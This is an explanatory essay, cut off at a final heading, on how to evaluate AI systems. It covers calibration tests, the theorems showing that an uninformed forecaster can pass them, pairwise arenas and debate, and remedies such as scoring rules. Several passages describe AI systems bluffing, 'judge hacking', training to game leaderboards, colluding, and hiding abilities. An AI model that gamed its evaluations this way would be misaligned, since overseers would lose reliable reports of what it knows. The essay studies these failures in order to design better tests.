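# When comparing AI systems head to head resists gaming better than scoring them one at a time

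## What do absolute and pairwise tests of AI systems measure?

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and judging what it produces. This is harder when the system may know more than the evaluator, who then has to tell real knowledge from a good imitation. An evaluator can score one system on its own, or give two systems the same task and decide which did better.

A medical example shows how hard it can be to choose between two answers without expertise. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do about written medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency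 care. Suppose instead that two different systems had given these replies to the same person, who had no medical training and had to pick between a correct reading of the symptoms and a fluent guess.

The wording of an AI system's answer gives little sign of whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification in about a third of the incomplete cases and mostly answered the rest as if nothing were missing. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers to the incomplete questions were hedged hardly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones, even though the model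 had to guess what the incomplete questions were about.

Ordinary readers do seem to catch some bad advice, but not reliably. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about common health complaints, five of which were inaccurate. About 77% rejected the bad advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision, and 36% thought that advice was accurate. The researchers labeled the replies themselves, with no clinician checking, so the percentages are rough.

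### Scores and comparisons

An *absolute evaluation* gives one system a score or a pass by a fixed standard, without reference to any other system. Bean and colleagues ran one alongside their study of the public. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers then gave the scenarios directly to three models from 2024 and counted how often each chose the doctors' answer. GPT-4o did so 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Readers can rank the models by these scores, but each model's score doesn't depend on how the other two performed.

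A *pairwise comparison* puts two systems on the same task and reports which did better. The test in *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) has three possible verdicts: the first expert is better informed, the second is, or the test is inconclusive. None of these verdicts measures how good the winner is. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example with weather forecasts. Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and one forecaster always announces a 60% chance while another always announces 10%. Both are wrong, but a sensible comparison should eventually favor the first. An absolute test of *calibration*, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would eventually fail both, since it rains on about half the days.

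Some pairwise tests borrow a little from absolute evaluation by letting people reject both answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter a medical question, see answers from two randomly chosen models and say which they prefer. They can also choose a tie or "neither". If they had to pick one of the models, it would be credited with a win even when both answers were bad.

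A comparison provides less information than an absolute test, but Kavaler and Smorodinsky justify it by considering someone who has to act. A patient who dismisses her only doctor is left with her own unsupported beliefs, which may be worse than the doctor's. If she has two doctors who disagree, she needs to know which one to follow, and a ranking is enough for that.

An *informed system* has the knowledge that the test is about. For a question with a settled answer, this means knowing the answer. For a forecast, it means knowing the true probabilities, but not necessarily the outcome. In the coin-toss climate, an informed forecaster says 50% every day, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A *bluffing system* lacks the knowledge but chooses answers that make it appear informed. The term describes the answers and doesn't imply intention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,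 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The same chatbot may be informed about one topic, such as heartburn, and bluff about another, such as headaches.

An absolute test can go wrong by failing an informed system or by passing a bluffing one. Avoiding just one of these errors is trivial, since a test that passes everybody never fails an informed system and a test that fails everybody never passes a bluffing one. The hard part is avoiding both. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, make this exact with a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob. Bob hands over a theory *P*, a rule that takes any record of past outcomes and returns a probability for the next one. Alice has a set *A<sub>P</sub>* of outcome sequences that she will accept as consistent with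 *P*. Her test protects an informed Bob if, for every theory *P*,

*P*(*A<sub>P</sub>*) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small chance of error that she is willing to tolerate. In words: if Bob's theory is true, the outcomes will very probably fall where Alice accepts it.

But Bob may know nothing, and he can pick his theory at random. Alice's test is a *manipulable test* if some random way of picking gives him a high probability of passing, whatever the outcomes are. A pass then carries almost no information, because Alice could have predicted it before seeing any outcomes. Many standard tests, including calibration, are manipulable.

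The serious error in a comparison is to name the bluffing system as the better informed of the two. *On Comparison Of Experts* calls a test error-free if it never ranks an expert who has the correct model below the other. An undecided verdict does not count as an error, so a test that never decided anything would qualify. To rule that out, Kavaler and Smorodinsky add a second requirement, roughly that if an event happens and one forecaster gave it a higher probability than the other did, the test must leave that forecaster a chance of being ranked higher.

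### Where the truth comes from

Absolute and pairwise tests both need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. That can be an outcome observed later, a judge's opinion, or a rival's answers and objections.

Forecasting contests score predictions against outcomes. In one run by the platform Metaculus, AI models forecast open questions and receive scores and ranks as the questions resolve (Metaculus, *FutureEval*). In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, according to *FutureEval spring results*. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus also compares the professionals directly with a team of the best bots, on a scale where zero means that both teams did equally well and a positive number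 means that the bots did better (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The great advantage of judging forecasts by outcomes is that fluent prose cannot change an outcome, such as the number of cars Tesla delivered. But the evaluator must wait for outcomes, and many questions never produce one. An outcome also doesn't reveal how probable it was. A dry day does not prove that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong, so the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a good record of forecasts.

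For most of what people ask chatbots, no later event will show which answer is better, so a *judge*, either a person or a model, has to decide. The best-known test that relies on judges is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The result is an *arena ranking*, a ranking of AI systems computed from many votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had cast more than 10 million such votes by June 2026.

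A vote records which answer someone prefers, and accuracy is only one reason people, even experts, prefer an answer. Clinicians on MedArena cited depth and detail in about a third of their explanations for their votes, and accuracy in about a fifth. They explained fewer than one vote in ten, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. A clinician may also assume both answers are accurate and choose on other grounds.

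An answer key is often also a judge's opinion, recorded in advance. Bean and colleagues, for example, used the agreement of three doctors as their standard. Because the doctors had already decided, no model's prose could sway them. But whoever writes the key must know the answers, so an evaluator who knows less than the systems under test cannot write one.

A rival system might point out flaws that a judge would miss alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In the medical case, the informed system could reply that the symptoms may mean a bleed and that lying down in a dark room would delay treatment. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to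 lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments in each setting. They compare the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals play a game. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the stronger player.

The word "debate" has two meanings in AI research. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from methods in which several models discuss a question and settle it by majority vote. In those methods, the models cooperate on an answer, and nobody tries to identify which of them is informed.

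### Who can game a test

Gaming a test means improving a system's result without increasing its knowledge of what is being tested. The system can do this through its answers, the developer can do it before the test begins, and voters can do it if the test uses votes.

The simplest way for a system to game a test is to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a system that picks at random among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, while one that says it doesn't know scores zero. Judges can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training a model on their ratings can teach it to sound like an expert without teaching it what an expert knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*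 (2026) calls it "judge hacking" when a system learns to exploit a judge's beliefs and biases.

Developers can also choose which system to submit, or train a system for the test. Arena lets them enter unreleased models under codenames, often several variants of one model. It adds a variant's score to the public leaderboard only if the developer releases that variant and it meets Arena's rules. Arena presents this practice as a way for the public to influence which models move forward. Wu and colleagues mention a prominent criticism, that developers can submit private models trained specifically to do well in the arena. Absolute evaluations have the same weakness when their questions are public, because developers can train on them. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios, partly to ensure that none had appeared in any model's training data.

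Voters cannot game a contest decided by observed outcomes, because it has no votes. Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, and Wu and colleagues observe that it does not require them to authenticate. MedArena admits only clinicians, though it verifies the credentials only of those in the United States. These checks do not prevent other kinds of gaming. A licensed doctor can still vote for a fluently written guess, and a developer can still enter ten variants and keep the best.

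A system that hides an ability poses a different problem, because the evaluator has to uncover knowledge instead of detecting that it is missing.

Comparing AI systems removes the need for a fixed standard, but the result then depends on which systems are compared. A bluffing system may be exposed by comparison with an informed one, yet win against another bluffing system. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, study the favorable case, in which one of two experts knows the true probabilities and the tester has to find out which. Someone comparing two commercial chatbots has no guarantee that either is informed. *Collusion* may also let both systems pass. The term covers deliberate coordination as well as shared origins, such as training data that taught both systems the same mistake. The question is when an evaluator can learn more from comparing two systems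 than from testing each against a fixed standard.

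## Why can an ignorant forecaster pass a test taken alone?

The calibration test compares a forecaster's probabilities with how often it rains over many days. If Bob says 70% on a hundred days and it rains on only thirty of them, Alice has good reason to dismiss him. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. Later work extended this result to nearly every test that judges one forecaster by comparing his forecasts with the outcomes.

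### The calibration test

The usual description of the test comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The tester collects all the days on which the forecaster announced roughly the same probability, finds the proportion of them that were rainy, and compares the two numbers. She does this for every probability he used. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, combines the comparisons into a single score,

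*K* = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*n*(*d*)/*T*) · |*a*(*d*) − *d*|,

where *T* is the number of days, *n*(*d*) is the number of days with forecast *d*, and *a*(*d*) is the proportion of those days on which it rained. A perfectly calibrated record scores zero. Suppose Bob says 70% on 40 days, of which 28 are rainy, and 20% on another 60 days, of which 18 are rainy. His 70% forecasts are exactly right and his 20% forecasts are ten points too low, so his score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

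People who say what they believe can fail this test badly. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote figures from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

An informed forecaster passes because his errors cancel out. When he gives rain a probability of *p*, his error is 1 − *p* if it rains and −*p* if it stays dry. If *p* is the true probability, his expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0, whatever happened on earlier days, so only luck can push the total far in one direction. The effect of luck shrinks with time. After *n* days with the same forecast, the typical gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain is at most 1/(2√*n*), which is five percentage points after 100 days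 and half a point after 10,000. This holds even if the days are neither alike nor independent.

Dawid proved a stronger result, which lets Alice select days by any rule she likes, such as only the days after a rainy one, provided she decides on each day before she sees its weather. If she selects infinitely many days, then with probability one the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days on those days shrinks to zero. So Alice can run the test without a theory of the weather and with little risk of failing an informed forecaster, which suits an evaluator who knows less than the forecaster.

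Dawid also saw that passing the test doesn't make forecasts good, since a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated too. But that forecaster at least has to know how often it rains.

### Passing without any knowledge of the weather

A cruder test, in which Alice only checks whether Bob's average forecast matches the overall proportion of rainy days, is even easier to game. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that passes it. Bob starts with 50%, then announces 100% whenever his average forecast is below the proportion of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever it is above. His errors always add up to plus or minus one half, so the size of his average error after *T* days is 1/(2*T*), whatever the weather. His individual forecasts are absurd and would fail the calibration test, which checks the 100% days and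 the 0% days separately.

The proofs that Bob can pass the calibration test in any climate assume the worst case, in which an opponent called Nature knows his method and chooses the weather to make him fail. Real weather isn't chosen this way, but a method that passes against Nature also passes in any other climate.

If Bob's method is deterministic, Nature can beat it by working out each forecast in advance and making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 points, and Bob's calibration score never falls below 0.5. Dawid had thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some way of forecasting could be calibrated on every sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out for deterministic methods by constructing, for each one, a true process in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals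 it.

Foster and Vohra showed that if Bob can choose his forecasts at random, he can bring his calibration score as close to zero as he likes, with probability as close to one as he likes, on every sequence. According to Hart, several journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a very simple method. Bob uses only forecasts on a grid, say the multiples of 10%. For each forecast *d* he keeps a running total,

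*G*(*d*) = (rainy days when he said *d*) − *d* × (all days when he said *d*),

which is positive if it rained more often than he said and negative if it rained less often. If some total is exactly zero, he announces that forecast. Otherwise he looks for two neighboring forecasts, the lower with a positive total and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0% can only err by too much rain and a forecast of 100% only by too little, so the sign must change somewhere in between. He then picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their totals.

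Suppose Bob has said 40% on ten days, six of them rainy, and 50% on twenty days, seven of them rainy. The totals are +2 and −3, so he says 40% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. He wants to keep the sum of the squared totals small. Apart from a term that never exceeds 1, a day changes this sum by twice *G*(*c*) × (*w* − *c*), where *c* is his forecast and *w* is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The expected value of that product is

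- 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.12 if it rains,
- −0.6 × 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.12 if it stays dry.

The two are equal, so Nature can't hurt Bob by choosing one weather over the other. The remaining 0.12 comes from the ten-point distance between the two forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Foster and Hart show that a slight variant of this method keeps the long-run calibration error to half a grid step.

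This works only if Nature can't see which forecast Bob has drawn. If it could, it would send rain after every 40% forecast and a dry day after every 50% forecast, and the expected value would rise from 0.12 to 1.32. The usual model is therefore an opponent who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). If the tester smooths the test, so that forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% count as nearly the same, Bob doesn't need the random draw. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method passes the smoothed test even when Nature sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

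Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", since Bob predicts nothing about tomorrow and only repairs his record.

### The argument as a game

The balancing method is specific to calibration. A more general argument, which Hart found in 1995, treats the test as a zero-sum game lasting *T* days. Each day Nature chooses the weather and Bob chooses a forecast from a finite grid. Both may randomize and remember all earlier days. Bob tries to keep the calibration score low, and Nature tries to make it high.

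Suppose first that Bob is an informed forecaster who knows Nature's strategy, including the odds of any dice Nature rolls but not how they will land. Each day he works out the probability of rain from the record so far and rounds it to the nearest 10%, so he says 70% when the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days with a 70% forecast, luck moves the frequency of rain by no more than about five points, so it rains on 60% to 80% of them. His error is at most ten points, and the same goes for every other forecast he uses often.

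Bob doesn't know Nature's strategy. But von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies to any zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies and may randomize among them. If Bob can reply to each of Nature's mixed (randomized) strategies in a way that keeps his expected score at or below some fixed value, then he has a single mixed strategy that does so against all of them.

In ordinary logic this would be a mistake. Every child has a mother, as Hart remarks, but there is no mother of all children. Randomizing makes it valid here. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same face. She can match any choice she knows beforehand, but no fixed choice matches both heads and tails. If she tosses her coin instead, she wins half the time whatever the other player chooses.

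Hart's version also bounds how long Bob needs. With *N* grid values, rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to his score, and luck adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) on average over *T* days. After *N*<sup>3</sup> days both are at most 1/(2*N*), so his expected score is at most 1/*N*. He can therefore get his expected error down to 10% in 1,000 days and to 1% in a million. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one.

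None of this requires the test to be about calibration. Take any test that ends in a pass or a fail and protects an informed Bob, so that he passes with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the truth is. Now let Bob's payoff be his probability of passing. A mixed strategy of Nature is just a probability distribution over sequences of outcomes. If Bob knew it, he could announce it as his theory, and Alice's protection for informed forecasters would give him a pass with probability at least 1 − ε. So he has a good reply to every mixed strategy of Nature. By the minimax theorem he then has a single random way of choosing his forecasts, ζ, such that

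ζ(Bob passes on *s*) ≥ 1 − ε − δ for every sequence of outcomes *s*,

where δ is as small as he likes. The δ is there because Bob has infinitely many theories to choose from, which calls for a more general minimax theorem and some technical conditions on the test.

Suppose Alice's test lasts one day, and she wants it to fail an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time. If Bob forecasts a 50% chance of rain, she can't fail him when it rains, because an informed forecaster who correctly said 50% would then fail half the time. She can't fail him when it stays dry, for the same reason. So Bob can be certain of passing by saying 50%, even if he knows nothing about the weather.

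Alice's protection for the informed forecaster is therefore what lets the bluffing one through. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper traces this to the fact that a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If Nature had a mixed strategy that Bob could not beat, and announced it, Bob could simply use it to forecast. (An informed rival breaks this step, because the rival knows which distribution the lottery picked.)

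### Which tests the result covers

An obvious response is to make the calibration test harder. Suppose the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry days, and Bob forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. He is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But two dry days are always followed by rain, so Alice could catch him by checking only the days that follow two dry ones. She could add more checks that each select days by what happened before them.

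In 2001, Ehud Lehrer showed in *Any Inspection Is Manipulable* that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any countable list of checks based on past outcomes. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this in 2003 to checks that also select days based on the forecast. Foster and Vohra noted in 2011 that a countable list can include every check a computer program could carry out.

Also in 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a similar result for tests that need not measure calibration. His theorem covers every test that ends after a fixed number of days, uses only the forecasts and outcomes from those days, and has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test with probability 1 − ε. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* extends the result to tests with no deadline, where Alice can keep collecting data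 and reject Bob on any day, as long as she bases the rejection only on the record up to that day. These include tests that compare the likelihood of Bob's forecasts with that of a fixed alternative.

Penalties don't help Alice either. Suppose an informed forecaster has up to a 5% chance of failing, and failure costs him 100. To be sure of attracting him, Alice has to pay at least 5. But a bluffing forecaster can keep his chance of failing barely above 5% on every sequence, so any payment slightly above 5 attracts him too, even if he expects the worst. A larger penalty only raises the payment the informed forecaster requires.

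Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, lets Alice judge an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes. If a true expert always passes her test, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. The theorem applies to Borel tests, a class that includes any test someone is likely to write down. Shmaya uses the axiom of choice to prove that exceptions exist, but the proof doesn't show how to construct them.

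These theorems share three assumptions:

- *No prior restriction on the truth.* Alice rules out no process in advance, however strange.
- *Forecasts only along the realized history.* Bob announces a probability for the next day, given what has actually happened. Alice never uses what he would have said if the weather had been different, or what he would say about later days.
- *No false rejections.* A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes, either always or with probability at least 1 − ε.

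Bob must also know the test. If Alice picks one at random, he needs to know the odds she gives each test, since Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass all such tests. Keeping the test secret might help her, but only while Bob can't guess how she chooses.

The first assumption is hard to drop without making Bob unnecessary. If Alice knew that every day had the same independent chance of rain, she could estimate that chance from the data and wouldn't need a forecaster, though milder restrictions are possible. The second matters because Alice could instead demand Bob's complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. That makes nonmanipulable tests possible, but Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) that, whatever test Alice uses, Bob can very probably avoid rejection for any number of days he chooses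 in advance.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything, and even weaker evidence that its forecasts are useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

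The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does separate them. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It can be split into two parts,

Brier score = calibration + refinement,

where calibration is now the average *squared* gap between forecasts and frequencies. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. The first forecaster has sorted the days perfectly into rainy and dry, and the second hasn't sorted them at all. Bob's balancing method takes care of the first part and does nothing for the second.

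Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, but setting a fixed pass mark on that score would not solve the absolute test's problem. If each day's weather is a fair coin toss, the informed forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25, the same as the useless forecaster scored where it rained every other day. Any pass mark strict enough to fail the useless forecaster, meaning one below 0.25, would also fail the informed one. Alice can learn little from the score until she knows how predictable the weather was, or how well somebody else forecast it.

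Calibration is still useful. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that it is equivalent to a guarantee for people who act on the forecasts. If they act as though the forecasts were true probabilities, no other way of matching actions to forecasts would have done noticeably better in the long run, under any bounded measure of gains and losses. A traveler who always hears 50% is at least not misled about how often it rains.

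Good calibration in public forecasts is therefore less impressive than it looks. By June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them had happened. Foster and Hart, who report these figures in a 2021 paper, suggest only that calibration is easy enough to achieve that it should surprise nobody. They do not suggest that the site balanced its errors on purpose.

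The theorems also don't show that a system can bluff its way through an ordinary benchmark, where an evaluator has fixed the right answers in advance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and the pass mark is 60. If the key is random, a system that knows only the odds can't expect more than 25 right answers, and has practically no chance of reaching 60. So the first step of the minimax argument fails, because the system has no good reply to a random key, which is a mixed strategy. The forecaster passed because his test accepted the correct odds instead of requiring the answers themselves, as the benchmark does.

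## Can a test of a single system be repaired?

The theorems about bluffing forecasters assume that Alice allows for every possible truth, hears Bob's forecasts only for the days that actually arrive, and almost never fails an informed forecaster. They also assume that Bob can compute for as long as he likes. Dropping any of these assumptions makes a better test possible, but each change has a drawback. Evaluators who test AI systems with questions have an advantage over Alice because they have an answer key. The main fault of these tests is that the usual marking rewards guessing.

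### Asking for the whole theory

Alice can demand Bob's complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every possible history. For a month of weather, that means more than a billion forecasts, though a computer program could supply them on request. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) found the first test of this kind that always passes an informed forecaster and that no random choice of theory can beat. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, as a result, nobody can work out the test's verdict even in an easy case, such as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day when every third day is dry and the rest are rainy.

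Olszewski and Sandroni's own test comes with an explicit recipe. Alice first lists weather sequences *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, … such that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. (All the sequences that stay dry from some day on would do.) For each listed sequence *s<sub>i</sub>* she then finds the first day *t* for which Bob's theory gives a chance of at most 1/2<sup>*k*+*i*</sup> to the following event: the weather matches *s<sub>i</sub>* up to day *t* and departs from it at some later time. If that event happens for any *i*, she rejects the theory. By the theory's own reckoning, the chance of a rejection is at most

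1/2<sup>*k*+1</sup> + 1/2<sup>*k*+2</sup> + … = 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is about 3% for *k* = 5. Suppose Bob's theory is a fair coin and *s*<sub>1</sub> is dry forever. With *k* = 5, Alice rejects him if the first six days are dry and it rains at any time after that. In the full version she rejects only if such an event occurs for every *k*, which removes even the 3% risk but makes her wait forever.

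Randomizing doesn't help Bob, because Alice uses the same list whatever theory he draws. For each sequence on the list, there is a day by which she has set the trap for nearly all the theories he might have drawn. If the weather follows the sequence up to that day and departs from it later, he almost certainly fails.

But such weather may be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that their test can reject a bluffing forecaster, and they say that it may not be likely to. Even if Alice could narrow the truth down to a finite list of theories, Bob could choose his theory at random in a way that would very probably pass under every theory on the list. The sequences on which he escapes form a "small" set, but only in a topological sense that has little to do with probability. In an example from Dekel and Feinberg's work, the sequences in which it rains on exactly 30% of days in the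 long run form a small set in this sense, yet if every day has an independent 30% chance of rain, the weather is certain to belong to it. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) acknowledges that this notion of size does not tell us the probability of exposing an uninformed expert.

### Inventing a rival

Alice can also divide the probability that Bob gave to the whole record by the probability that some benchmark gave to it. Bob passes if this *likelihood ratio* is above 1.

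*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows that this test is easy to beat if Bob may announce any theory he likes. Bob picks one ten-day record at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the benchmark's probability for every other record. He then beats the benchmark unless the weather produces the record he ruled out. There are 1,024 possible records, so he passes with at least 99.9% probability in any climate.

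He can't do this if Alice knows enough to refuse such theories. Suppose she knows that every day has the same independent chance of rain, and only accepts theories of that form. Her benchmark is the average of the probabilities that all these theories give to the record. After 100 days, 50 of them rainy, a forecaster who said 50% gave the record about eight times the benchmark's probability, and one who said 70% gave it about 1/760 of that probability. Anyone who said between 40% and 60% would pass. Alice doesn't need a forecaster for a climate this simple, but Pomatto proves that the method also works when tomorrow's chances depend on today's weather, and in many less regular climates.

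In general, Alice needs an average of the admissible theories that is very different from every one of them. Where such an average exists, a likelihood-ratio test against it protects informed forecasters, and whatever strategy a bluffing forecaster tries, he will very probably fail if a certain admissible theory is true. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given protection for informed forecasters, some test of this form is the hardest to manipulate. But no suitable average exists if Alice has a favorite model and admits only theories close to it, because any average of those theories is also close to it. And if the truth lies outside the theories she admits, she rejects an informed forecaster without looking at his record.

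Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, uses Alice's own forecasts as the benchmark. She starts with beliefs about which theories are likely, updates them as she observes the weather, and uses them to make a forecast each day. To pass, Bob needs a likelihood ratio against her that stays above 1 in the long run. He also has to keep disagreeing with her enough that the squared differences between their forecasts add up to infinity. Otherwise he could make risky forecasts until he was ahead and then copy hers forever.

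Disagreeing with the evaluator tends to lower an uninformed forecaster's likelihood ratio. Say Alice, the evaluator, forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day and Bob forecasts 60%. A rainy day multiplies his likelihood ratio by 1.2 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.8. These average 1, but one rainy day and one dry day together multiply it by 0.96, and after 100 days, half of them rainy, it has fallen to 0.13. Stewart proves that, by Alice's own beliefs, a bluffing forecaster fails with probability one whatever he does. An informed forecaster fails only where Alice's forecasts quickly approach the true probabilities, in which case she hardly needs him. The guarantee against bluffing depends on Alice's beliefs, so an evaluator whose beliefs are badly wrong can't rely on it.

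In both Pomatto's and Stewart's tests, Bob competes with a forecaster that Alice has built, so the tests already resemble comparisons. How good that forecaster is depends on what Alice knows, which may be very little.

### Limiting the bluffer's computing power

In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) leave Alice as ignorant as before but limit Bob's computing power. In their simplest example, she writes rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and reads the record as a number followed by a list of factors. Bob passes if the list is not the number's correct prime factorization. If it is correct, she checks what probability he gave to those factors once the number was known, and fails him if it was below ε. If Bob knows the true probabilities, he fails with probability below ε, because he fails only when the correct factors turn up despite having a true chance below ε.

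To pass on every record, a bluffing Bob would have to give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing factors at random from his forecast and multiplying them to check. With ε at 5%, this would take about 20 draws on average. Fortnow and Vohra thought a fast method of factoring was unlikely to exist, since much commercial cryptography depends on there being none.

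Real weather doesn't encode factorizations, though, so in practice everybody would pass this test. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on Bob's computing time, there is a test that no bluffing forecaster within the limit can always pass, but Alice needs somewhat more computing time than Bob to run it. Neither result repairs the calibration test, which a bluffing forecaster can pass by keeping a few running totals.

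### Paying for forecasts

Alice may not need a verdict if she can offer terms that only an informed forecaster would accept. When the test is manipulable, any payment that attracts an informed forecaster also attracts a bluffing one. Suppose instead that the test is nonmanipulable and fails an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, and that Bob values the payment at 1 and the penalty for failing at 2. If Bob is informed, he expects to gain at least 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. If he is bluffing, he is almost sure to fail on some outcomes, where he expects to lose nearly 1. He therefore declines if he judges the offer by its worst case, though Olszewski and Sandroni admit that a bolder bluffing forecaster might accept.

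Alice can also tie the payment to a score. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If the true chance of rain is *p* and Bob says *f*, his expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

He can't influence *p*(1 − *p*), and the squared term is zero only when he says *p*. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) derives an equivalent formula for any number of outcomes.

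A payment based on this score can even keep bluffing forecasters away, if Alice knows that the questions aren't too hard. Suppose she knows that tomorrow's chance of rain is either below 25% or above 75%, and offers Bob $200 minus $1,000 times his Brier score. If Bob is informed, his expected score is below 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so he gains more than $12.50 on average. If he is bluffing, any forecast he gives has an expected score of at least 0.25 either when rain is certain or when a dry day is certain, so in the worst case he loses at least $50 on average. This works because of a theorem by Moshe Babaioff and colleagues (2011), cited by Pomatto, which shows that payments can separate informed forecasters from bluffers exactly when some mixture of the chances Alice considers possible, such as 50% here, is one she has ruled out.

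In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski aim only to keep Bob from doing harm, not to find out whether he knows anything. Alice acts on his forecasts. After a grace period whose length Bob chooses, she dismisses him permanently if her average result, including what she pays him, falls below what she would have got with her usual methods. While he stays, she covers his costs and adds a small bonus that grows with her gains. If Alice is infinitely patient, she does almost as well as she could with an honest informed expert, and loses almost nothing to an ignorant one. If she cares even slightly more about the near future than the distant future, no such scheme works unless she can rehire an expert she has dismissed.

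### Penalties for wrong answers

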